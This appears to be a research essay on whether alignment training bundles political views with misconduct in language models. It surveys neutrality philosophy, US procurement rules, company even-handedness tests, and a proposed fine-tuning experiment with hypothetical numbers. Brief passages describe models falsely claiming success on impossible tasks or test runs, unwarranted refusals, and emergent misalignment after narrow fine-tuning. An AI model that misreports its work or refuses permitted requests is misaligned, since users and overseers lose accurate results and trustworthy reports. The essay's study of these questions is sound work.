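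The behavior of current models is further reason to doubt that the lean is inevitable. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that models lean furthest left in English and are more centrist or even right-leaning in some other languages, such as Turkish and Romanian. If the lean followed from honesty and harmlessness, the language of the prompt shouldn't affect it much. Harrison (2025) describes research in which a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and users trusted the neutral answers more.

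### How much honesty can explain

On some subjects, honesty does favour one side. A model that tells the truth about vaccines will contradict some people on the far right more often than it contradicts most other voters. The facts can also favour the right. Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, and opposition to it has historically been stronger on the left. Parties also change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that most Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs, so a model that still cites it now looks more left-wing even though its answer hasn't changed.

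The part of Hagendorff's case that holds is that honesty can give a model a measurable political lean. Suppose evidence settles 20 of the 100 questions on a test, 15 in favour of the left and 5 in favour of the right. An honest model would give 15 left-leaning answers and 5 right-leaning ones to those 20. Even if it was even-handed on the other 80, it would lean left overall, and removing that lean would make it less honest.

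However, honesty alone could explain GPT-5.5's results only if the evidence favoured the left on about two thirds of the questions that remained after the fringe ones were removed. The Post's subjects included the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy, which evidence alone can't settle. Hagendorff also suggests that scientific consensus explains why reward models trained on truth lean left, but those models leaned further left on labour unions than on climate change.

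Chatbots also make too many factual errors for a political lean to be taken as a sign of truthfulness. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections from four major chatbots contained at least one factual error.

Hagendorff's warning about false balance is still serious. The Decoder similarly argues that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini, the most balanced model by the Post's measure, was also the only one to offer an argument for conquering new territory, namely that it could strengthen the American economy. Training a model to do well on that test would reward answers like this.

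Balance doesn't always make a model less accurate, though. Without the Post's word limit and style rules, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave both sides far more often, and nobody had asked them to be less truthful. A developer can ask a model to give both sides on the death penalty and still require it to state the facts about vaccines.

No one seems to have replied directly to Hagendorff, but other researchers disagree about two of the claims in the final step. Hagendorff calls neutrality neither feasible nor desirable, whereas *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, tries to give it a usable definition. Aldahoul and colleagues partly agree with Hagendorff, since they avoid the word "bias" on the grounds that nobody has properly defined the neutral point.

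Researchers also disagree about how much a lean matters. CHAI cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models told to argue one side changed people's views, but they detected no effect when the models conversed naturally. If the second result holds up, there is less reason to worry about models swaying voters than many papers suggest. Neither experiment tested what happens when developers train a model on the political views it disfavours.

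### When would a link with bad conduct be correct?

Hagendorff's argument is about which way models lean and doesn't imply bundling. But if harmlessness required left-wing politics, training a model toward the right should make it more harmful, and a learned link between right-wing views and harm would be correct. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4.1 became slightly better at challenging dangerous delusions after training on right-leaning academic economics but worse after training on right-leaning business advice.

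*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that the link is a mistake. AI companies work hardest to prevent far-right bigotry, because it causes the worst scandals. On the internet, such bigotry often appears alongside links to mainstream Republican websites, so a model trained to avoid it may also learn to "flinch" at ordinary conservative positions. The post gives no experimental evidence for this, but the explanation could be tested. If it is right, the effect should be strongest on subjects that often attract abuse, such as immigration, and weak on subjects like accounting rules. A lean that came from honesty should follow the evidence, whichever side it favoured.

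Three questions show where each explanation works best.

**Are human emissions the main cause of recent global warming?** The evidence shows that they are, and an honest model should say so to everyone. Hagendorff is right here. A model that learned to treat denial as a sign of unreliable information would have learned something useful. This wouldn't count as bundling, because denial is a factual error. The model would still be wrong to treat denial as a sign of malice, because most people who deny this believe what they say. Someone can also accept the science and still oppose a carbon tax.

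Should the state execute a murderer if guilt is certain and the execution will deter nobody? The question stipulates the main facts, so honesty does little to answer it. Hagendorff's best argument would be that such an execution causes harm and prevents none. A supporter of the death penalty could answer that the murderer deserves it and that a lesser punishment wrongs the victim. Being harmless in conversation doesn't settle which of them is right. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both gave arguments against the death penalty in the Post's test, although most Americans have supported it for decades. If training had taught them to link that support with cruelty in general, it would have taught them something false about a great many people.

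Whether the United States should put tariffs on imported steel is partly a factual question. Tariffs usually raise prices for domestic buyers, and an honest model should say so even to a user who would prefer otherwise. But a conservative might accept higher prices to keep steel mills running in case of war, and a trade unionist might accept them to save a town's main employer. If raters mark down only the false claim that tariffs cost Americans nothing, the model can learn to correct that error and still present either argument fairly. The model may learn to treat both people's views as suspect if raters mark down every defence of tariffs.

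## Who may decide which political views count as harmful?

When raters judge defences of a steel tariff, the AI company's own staff usually tell them which ones to mark down. Companies rarely publish these detailed instructions. Political philosophers have long debated the similar question of when a state may favour some citizens' ideas about how to live over others', and much of that debate is about what state neutrality would mean.

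### What neutrality could mean

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten separates the intentions behind a policy from the policy itself and from its expected effects. A state can therefore be neutral in several ways between conceptions of the good (ideas about what makes a life worthwhile).

- Its *aim* is neutral if it isn't trying to make any particular conception more or less successful.
- Its *justification* is neutral if its basic reason for the policy doesn't depend on judging one conception better than another.
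- The *effects* are neutral if the policy isn't expected to help some conceptions more than others, compared with a suitable baseline.

Patten thinks all of these miss something and adds neutrality of *treatment*, which requires the policy itself to help or hinder rival conceptions equally.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that these principles, though meant for states, also apply to AI developers. Suppose a country is debating whether people should be able to change their legal sex by signing a declaration. Testers at an AI company notice that some of its model's answers against the policy insult transgender people. The company could tell raters to mark down every answer that opposes the policy, or to mark down insults from either side.

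| Sense of neutrality | Mark down all opposition | Mark down insults from either side |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Neutral, if the company only wants fewer insults | Neutral |
| Justification | Neutral, if the reason isn't that opponents are wrong | Neutral |
| Treatment | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Effects | Not neutral | Depends on who gets marked down in practice |

The first rule resembles Patten's example of legislators who establish an official church. They don't know whether the religion is true, but they expect citizens to respect the state more if it associates itself with the majority's faith. Their aim and justification are neutral, yet most people would say they favour one religion.

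The rule against insults is much fairer, but it could still have lopsided effects. Imagine that raters wrongly flag 20 of every 100 polite answers against the policy and only 2 of every 100 polite answers in favour, because the polite opponents use words that the raters have mostly seen in abuse. The company never intended this. The model might nevertheless learn to treat opposition to the policy as rule-breaking and link it with other misconduct. That would be bundling by a developer with a neutral aim, a neutral justification and a neutral written rule. (This is less likely if raters mark down insults much more often than polite opposition.)

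Bundling is an effect, and philosophers who defend neutrality usually don't ask for neutral effects. They have good reason not to, since almost any law makes some ways of life harder. Wall, a critic cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, thinks they dismiss the idea of neutral effects too quickly. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) argues that a law can affect people unequally and still be neutral, as long as the people it coerces have sufficient reason of their own to comply.

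A ban on insults could pass that test even if it blocks more answers for one side. Bundling probably could not, because polite opponents of the gender policy have no reason to accept a model that associates them with deceit, and neither does anyone else who wants accurate answers. The company also can't justify to them a link it doesn't know about. So a person can object to bundling even if they reject neutral effects as a general standard.

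### Why a company's good judgement may not be enough

Editors and teachers have political prejudices too, but they don't all have the same ones. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, make a similar point about self-driving cars. Some human drivers protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians, but if every car were designed to protect its passengers this way, the risk to pedestrians would become part of the transport system. Similarly, if one popular model treated a political view as suspect, people who hold that view would face suspicion in every task they use the model for.

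Schuster and Kilov describe two good reasons to accept a decision you disagree with. You might have grounds to think that whoever made it knows better, as when you defer to a surgeon, or you might accept the procedure behind it, as when your candidate loses an election. Neither reason applies when an AI company decides which views on gender policy are harmful, because nobody elected its staff or can verify that they are experts on the morality of the question.

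*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also argues that better alignment doesn't solve this problem. The paper treats a power as legitimate when the public recognises it as justified, and uses social media as its example. Platforms had too much influence over public life to be seen as merely private, but were too interested in profit for people to believe they were acting in the public interest.

Unlike states, AI companies don't send anyone to prison, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor. This is a good reason to hold them to a lower standard than states on visible matters, such as a blunt tone or a tendency to refuse. It is a weaker defence of bundling, because users can't leave over something they can't see, and most leading models lean in the same direction anyway.

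### Principles that opponents could accept

The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens in a democracy should justify their positions to each other with reasons that any citizen could reasonably accept, an idea known as public reason. Gabriel (2020) applies a similar idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral principles.

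Gabriel and Keeling later argued in *A Matter of Principle* that the popular goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless has the wrong kind of justification, because it doesn't take seriously the need to justify a system to everyone it affects. They propose instead aligning models with principles that result from a fair process for weighing people's claims. In the example, both sides of the gender debate could accept a principle against insults, but opponents of the policy would have no reason to accept a principle against opposing it.

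*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested Rawls's idea of having people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind this veil more often chose principles for AI that prioritised the worst-off. Concern for fairness explained the pattern better than political orientation did. This offers some hope that the left and the right could agree on a procedure. But how much priority the worst-off should get is one of their main economic disagreements, so a model trained on the result might not seem neutral to someone who favours lower taxes. The principle also doesn't help a rater decide whether an argument about legal sex is harmful.

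Thomas Nagel objected that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point already assumes a liberal, individualistic idea of a good life. Patten admits in reply that neutrality rests on a value that isn't neutral, which is a fair opportunity for everyone to live by their own convictions. On this view, positions that would deny others this opportunity have no claim to neutral treatment. This would let a developer treat Nazism as harmful without treating either opposition to abortion or support for it as harmful.

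Rawls's theory still leaves hard cases. Each side in the abortion debate thinks the other would deny someone a fundamental right. Fisher and colleagues point out that Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, so a company that adopts his theory will have to decide for itself where reasonable disagreement ends.

### Asking the public

One alternative to the company making that decision is to ask the people affected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse, and describes efforts to collect them from representative samples. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives principles from people's reasons and values as well as their preferences, and draws on Rawls's idea of public reason to evaluate the principles for fairness and consensus. In user studies described in Duke University's *Duke Researcher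 Advances New Approaches to Making AI Safer and More Accountable*, participants rated principles built from public input as more representative of public concerns than those built from preference data alone. These ratings don't show how a model trained on the principles would treat a political minority.

Schuster and Kilov doubt that public input can do the job. Its appeal comes partly from the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority is more reliable than its members if each of them is right more than half the time. With three independent voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

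*P* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three voters judge independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.65. If each has only a 0.4 chance, that probability falls to about 0.35, and adding more voters lowers it further. When people label blurred photographs of faces, a developer can check the labels against clear pictures of the same people. A contested moral question has no agreed answer to check against, so nobody can show whether each voter is more likely to be right or wrong.

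Schuster and Kilov also argue that contributing data isn't like taking part in an election, and that training from human feedback and Constitutional AI have the same weaknesses. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats human preferences as evidence about how to align a model but not as the final standard. It calls for a procedure that can tell legitimate disagreement from preventable harm.

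A simple majority vote among raters could even encourage bundling. If four fifths of a panel support the gender policy and flag whatever they find harmful, the vote may go against polite opponents in nearly every close case. A panel that accurately represented the country would have the same problem whenever public opinion was lopsided.

CHAI avoids this by proposing a standard, "maximum equal approval", that gives each side equal weight whatever its size. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective alongside others. The best answer has the highest approval rate that all sides reach. Suppose one answer satisfies 80 per cent of a policy's supporters and 30 per cent of its opponents, a second satisfies 50 per cent of each, and a third satisfies 20 per cent of each. The second answer is best under this standard.

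This is the most practical of the proposals, because a developer could train a model to predict people's approval and use it in place of an ordinary reward model. Opponents of a view would judge only whether their own side was treated fairly. The highest achievable score may be low, since people with strong opinions tend to see even careful reporting as biased. Someone also has to decide which positions are significant enough to include. CHAI suggests those that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. That standard might exclude rare views, even though they could be among those most at risk of bundling.

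### Settling for approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, because a moderate position is still a position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Hagendorff draws a similar conclusion and defends the left-wing lean, but Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to get closer to it.

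| Approach | What happens | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no answer | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still do harm |
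| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers can't suit the individual |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's outlook | Users see fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different outlooks | Some of the models may be unsafe |

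Whether a model should present several viewpoints or give a plain answer depends on the question. In a small test of older models, researchers wanted several viewpoints on questions asking for a political opinion, and GPT-4o presented them in response to 99.3 per cent of those questions. The researchers wanted a plain answer to questions about universal human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in response to 68.8 per cent of them.

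Letting users choose a model's political outlook would spare the developer from picking one for everybody. But if bundling is real, someone who asks for a socialist or conservative version could get a model that is also somewhat more willing to deceive. A market with many models wouldn't necessarily help, since progressive and conservative companies might each end up with models that treat the other side as suspect.

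A developer might also state its political views openly. Fisher and colleagues note that American companies have free-speech rights, and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation decisions as protected speech. On this view, an AI company is like a newspaper with an editorial line, and an open slant serves the public better than a false claim of neutrality. For example, a company could openly favour the gender policy and let customers decide whether they mind.

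However, a developer can disclose only what it knows about its model. Gab's Arya, for example, often gave only left-leaning arguments despite its conservative brief. Fisher and colleagues also cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. It is defensible for a developer to give a model openly stated values, but the developer still needs to check what else its training has taught the model.

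### What the American government requires

The most important American rule on political lean in AI is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires those models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

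The word "intentionally" makes this partly a test of whether a developer aimed to be neutral, so a developer that produced bundling by accident would not have violated that sentence. The order's exception also allows openly held values, because companies can comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations.

The order itself may not be neutral. DEI is the only dogma it names, and at the signing Trump said that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order could be justified on neutral grounds, because government staff need accurate answers. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, and people of any politics could object to that. But its definition of DEI covers racial discrimination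 and the distortion of facts as well as concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, whose importance informed people dispute. If a company told raters to mark down everything in that definition, it would penalise contested positions along with falsehoods, and bundling might begin this way.

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts Trump's order with President Biden's, which warned that AI could worsen existing inequities. Trump instead treats the focus on equity as the harm. If developers retrained their models to suit each president, the views treated as harmful could change with every election.

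In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may ask for more, including how the vendor trained the model, what its filters block and how it performed on pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

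Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, proposed a strict contract clause early in 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) again named DEI as a dogma and allowed the government to test models with benchmarks that it didn't have to disclose. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the clause gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* points out that the government might consider a company's tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, to be ideological.

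A revised draft dropped the reference to DEI but kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft. CGP (2026), which represents government contractors, pointed out that most of its members build on other companies' models and can't generally guarantee that those models are neutral.

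The final clause is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops the ban on partisan judgements and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

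The Pentagon took the opposite approach the next day. In a memo described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied template contract language for enforcing both principles. A company that sells the same model to both buyers may therefore face two different standards of neutrality.

China's rules openly favor one political view. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and list it alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. A developer might well train a model to avoid everything on the list at once. If its raters also marked down peaceful arguments for multiparty elections, the model could learn to associate advocates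 of democracy with terrorists.

### What the companies promise

Companies' own rules matter more to most users than procurement law does. The leading American developers have published broadly similar rules but revise them often.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to take an objective point of view by default and to present the strongest arguments for several positions where people disagree about values. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. It asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on issues like abortion. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app call for several viewpoints on contested political subjects unless the user asks for a particular one.

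When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides. The instructions xAI published for Grok 4 in July 2025 let the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a forced choice on a subjective political question. For a time, they also included a line about politically incorrect claims.

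Most of these rules call for neutral treatment of political views, and for reasonable pluralism in particular. They cover what a model writes about politics, so a model could follow all of them and still become less honest after a customer fine-tuned it on one side's economic views.

### Could correcting a lean do harm?

If bundling is real, a developer who shifts a model's politics left or right to satisfy a government buyer could make the model more dangerous. The evidence that this happens is thin. The most suggestive result comes from training on right-leaning business answers, and it still needs to be replicated.

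GSA's clause covers part of this risk. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful. A developer that weakened the guardrails while correcting a political lean would have to report it, but the requirement helps only if the developer checks for such damage.

A company that liked its model's political lean, or didn't want to pay for retraining, could also use the risk as an excuse and say that it can't make the model more balanced without making it unsafe. Outsiders would struggle to check that claim, and the company could cite the executive order, which tells OMB to account for technical limitations.

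The company should therefore have to show that the problem exists in its own model. It should at least show that training toward the disfavoured view produces more misconduct than training on opposing or balanced answers. It should also explain why balanced data wouldn't be enough, since a developer can usually reduce a lean without making the model partisan in the other direction. Even a convincing result would justify only a delay. If the company's own training created the link, its mistake has given users who hold the disfavoured view a worse product, which is a reason to repair the model.

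Governments could also misuse the idea. An official who disliked a safety rule could call it bundled ideology and demand its removal. GSA's first draft came close to giving officials that power, because it barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of a company's own discretionary policies. Anyone who says a safety rule discriminates against a political view should have to meet the same burden of proof as the company, by showing that the rule applies to polite statements of that view as well as the abuse it was written to stop.

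## How can bundling be detected?

The most direct way to look for bundling is to train copies of a model on opposing political views and check whether any of them behaves worse on tasks unrelated to politics. The political tests that AI companies publish instead measure how evenly a finished model treats the two sides, which is useful but doesn't show what the model has learned to associate with either side.

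### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests taking opposite sides on the same issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates whether the two answers are equally helpful. A model would get a low score if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

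In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The newer Claude models Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99 per cent in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site could not find how many prompt pairs that run used, what judge scored it or its margin of error.

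The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, and a judge model from another company rated two of the Claude models as even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent.

These scores depend heavily on what counts as even-handed. Models scored far lower when Phan and colleagues compared tone and framing. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

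OpenAI uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while in the angriest conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

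OpenAI's latest published scores seem to be from October 2025, when its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier models (lower is better). Angry liberal questions pulled answers away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones. Of the five faults, dismissing the user's view is the closest to bundling, because a model that linked a view with bad character might show contempt for people who hold it. OpenAI found this fault rare.

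### What individual users see

Both companies' tests leave out what a chatbot already knows about the person asking, which affects real conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports an audit of ChatGPT with 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, a browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

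Asking the same question twice with memory off showed how much answers vary without personalisation. Two judge models rated each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being told whether it was personalised. Personalised answers differed from unpersonalised ones by about 0.1 points more than two unpersonalised answers differed from each other. They also shifted slightly toward the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

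The results are preliminary, and the effect is small and looks more like flattery than suspicion. However, the reported shift is an average across Democrats and Republicans, which could hide different treatment of the two groups.

### Why slant is the wrong thing to measure

Political slant and bundling can each occur without the other. Suppose alignment training has taught a model to present both sides of every debate and to associate arguing for only one side with dishonesty. Its answers would look even-handed, but if a customer fine-tuned it to argue for lower immigration, or for a wealth tax, it might start misleading users about other topics.

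A high even-handedness score can't rule out bundling, particularly when the developer has trained for it. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer without revealing whether it is conservative or liberal, so a score of 99 per cent mostly shows that this training worked. Customers who build on Claude through Anthropic's API don't have to follow the same standard. They can give Claude a political perspective, and they are the most likely to run into bundling.

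A political test can also miss harm that occurs outside political conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations and estimates that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations on Claude.ai touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If a change in a model's politics made it more deceptive in general, most of the deception could happen in the other 94 per cent.

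Companies also test for misconduct already. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports political even-handedness in one chapter and deception and other misconduct in another. But comparing the two sets of scores across finished models reveals little about bundling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests, yet got the best score so far on Anthropic's main alignment audit. Two releases differ in many ways, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the change in even-handedness was connected to the other results.

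### A full test

A test for bundling has to change a model's politics, keep everything else the same, and then look for misconduct.

1. *Write matched pairs and have people from both sides check them.* The two answers in a pair should have the same length and tone and, ideally, accept the same facts. On rent control, one answer might argue that letting tenants stay near their jobs matters more than the new homes that rent control would prevent. The other would argue that the new homes matter more. Supporters and opponents of rent control then check that each answer puts their own side fairly. Graham and colleagues had six models from six companies sort their music answers and test options by political side without seeing the labels, and the models agreed with the intended side in 92 per cent of 3,107 judgements. That is a good check on which side an answer supports, but people still need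 to check that neither side sounds ruder or more foolish.

2. *Fine-tune copies of the model on left-leaning, right-leaning and apolitical opinions.* The apolitical copies are the control, and their training answers should be just as opinionated, because learning to be blunt can loosen a model's restraint. The opinions should also be ordinary ones, such as preferring mountains to beaches, since training on unpopular tastes has caused misalignment and even a taste in music can carry political associations. Researchers should train several copies on each dataset with different seeds, the random numbers that settle details such as the order of the examples. They should also check that the left-leaning and right-leaning copies moved about equally far on new political questions. If one side's copies moved twice as far, any extra misconduct might come from the size of the change.

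3. *Measure misconduct on tasks with no political content.* These should include deception and harmful advice. Anthropic's automated audit, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) explains, puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and the company has broadened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks. Those suit a bundling test well, because the model must either admit that it failed or pretend that it succeeded.

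4. *Compare directions inside the copies.* Persona vectors can supply a direction for harm. Researchers can measure whether the copies that moved furthest along it also misbehave most, then remove that direction from a partisan copy while it answers. If the misconduct falls but the political opinions stay, the harm direction was probably responsible for the misconduct, and a developer could hope to separate the two.

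5. *Repeat the grading with different judges and with political content hidden.* Before the judges see an answer, someone deletes any political remarks and anything that reveals which copy wrote it. Some tasks need no judge at all. If a model reports that it ran a set of software tests, the computer's log shows whether it did.

6. *Run the test in reverse.* Other copies learn from harmful answers or from good answers to the same questions. Researchers then ask which statement in each matched pair these copies prefer, and have them write about the same issues at length. The harmful data should cover several unrelated subjects, and researchers should ask each question more than once, because random answers can look like a move to the political centre.

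No published study appears to have carried out all six steps on any model.

### An invented result

Suppose researchers have completed the first three steps and counted how often each kind of copy misbehaves. Two numbers summarise the result:

shared effect = (right + left) / 2 − control

asymmetry = right − left

The shared effect is how much more model copies with political opinions, left or right, misbehave than copies with apolitical ones. The asymmetry is how much more the right-leaning copies misbehave than the left-leaning ones, so it is negative if the left-leaning copies are worse.

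Say the control copy misbehaves in 5 per cent of 1,000 answers, the right-leaning copy in 9 per cent and the left-leaning copy in 7 per cent. The shared effect is 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points and the asymmetry is 9 − 7 = 2 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the asymmetry is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points. The 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −0.4 to 4.4 points. It includes zero, so the researchers have not established any asymmetry. They haven't shown that the two sides are equal either, because a gap of four points would also fit the data. The interval for the shared effect runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points, so chance in the sampling of answers is unlikely to explain that one.

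These results do not establish that right-wing views are bundled with misconduct more than left-wing views are, because the interval for the asymmetry includes zero. A researcher who only compared each copy with the control might wrongly conclude that right-wing views are bundled and left-wing views are not. The right-leaning copy is 4 points above the control, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.2, while the left-leaning copy is 2 points above it, with an interval of −0.1 to 4.1.

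The shared effect might come from the subject matter. Taxes and crime are weightier subjects than beaches, and a model might change more after training on any serious subject. Researchers could check this by training another set of copies on balanced answers to the political questions. If those copies also misbehaved in 8 per cent of their answers, the subject would be a better explanation than partisanship.

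### Why extra copies matter more than extra answers

Collecting more answers from the same copies would not settle the asymmetry. With 1,500 answers from each, the same percentages would give an interval that just excludes zero, but this would only show that these particular copies differ. Two copies trained on identical data with different seeds may also differ, and more answers from a single copy would not show by how much.

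Suppose the true rate of misconduct varies between seeds with a standard deviation of τ. If researchers train *k* copies on one side's data and collect *n* answers from each, the variance of that side's average is roughly

τ² / *k* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*kn*)

where *p* is the rate of misconduct. Extra answers shrink only the second term, while extra copies shrink both. The table shows the margin of error on the asymmetry in the invented example if τ is 2 percentage points.

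| Copies per side | Answers per copy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±6.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | ±3.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | ±1.3 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers from one copy barely reduces the margin of error. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over ten copies halves it, though this requires training more models. Researchers would also have to estimate τ from the copies, which widens the margin a little, so an asymmetry of 2 points would remain borderline with ten copies.

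Nobody knows the value of τ for political fine-tuning. The suggestive result on right-leaning business advice comes from one training run per dataset. Graham and colleagues repeated their prompting experiments with five seeds, but the seeds only changed which examples went into the prompt.

### When the judge creates the result

A small bias in the judge could produce the whole asymmetry. In the invented example, the 2-point difference is 20 answers out of 1,000. If the judge flags 20 harmless answers from the right-leaning copy because they sound stern, two equally well-behaved copies could appear to differ.

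Agreement between judges gives only partial reassurance. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of individual ratings, compared with 85 per cent for people in a similar exercise. The models' 8 per cent disagreement is still four times the asymmetry in the example. Random disagreements fall on both sides and mostly cancel out, but disagreements caused by a consistent difference in standards would not.

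Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes such a difference between two judges. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The gap between the two judges was largest for Llama 4, so a researcher who used only one judge could have reached a noticeably different conclusion about that model.

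Two judges can also share a bias, so hiding the political content from them matters. If the asymmetry then disappears, the judges were probably reacting to the opinions. But heavy editing can also remove the misconduct, so it is worth having people read a sample of the answers before and after the editing.

### What steering can add

Steering a model toward one behaviour can also change others, which suggests the model may represent those behaviours in overlapping ways.

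Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, tested five steering methods on two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests, to invent fewer facts or to show less demographic bias, then measured ten other behaviours, including politics. The politics test used 750 prompts in which the model had to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement. The statements came from pairs that Fulay and colleagues had created for their study of reward models.

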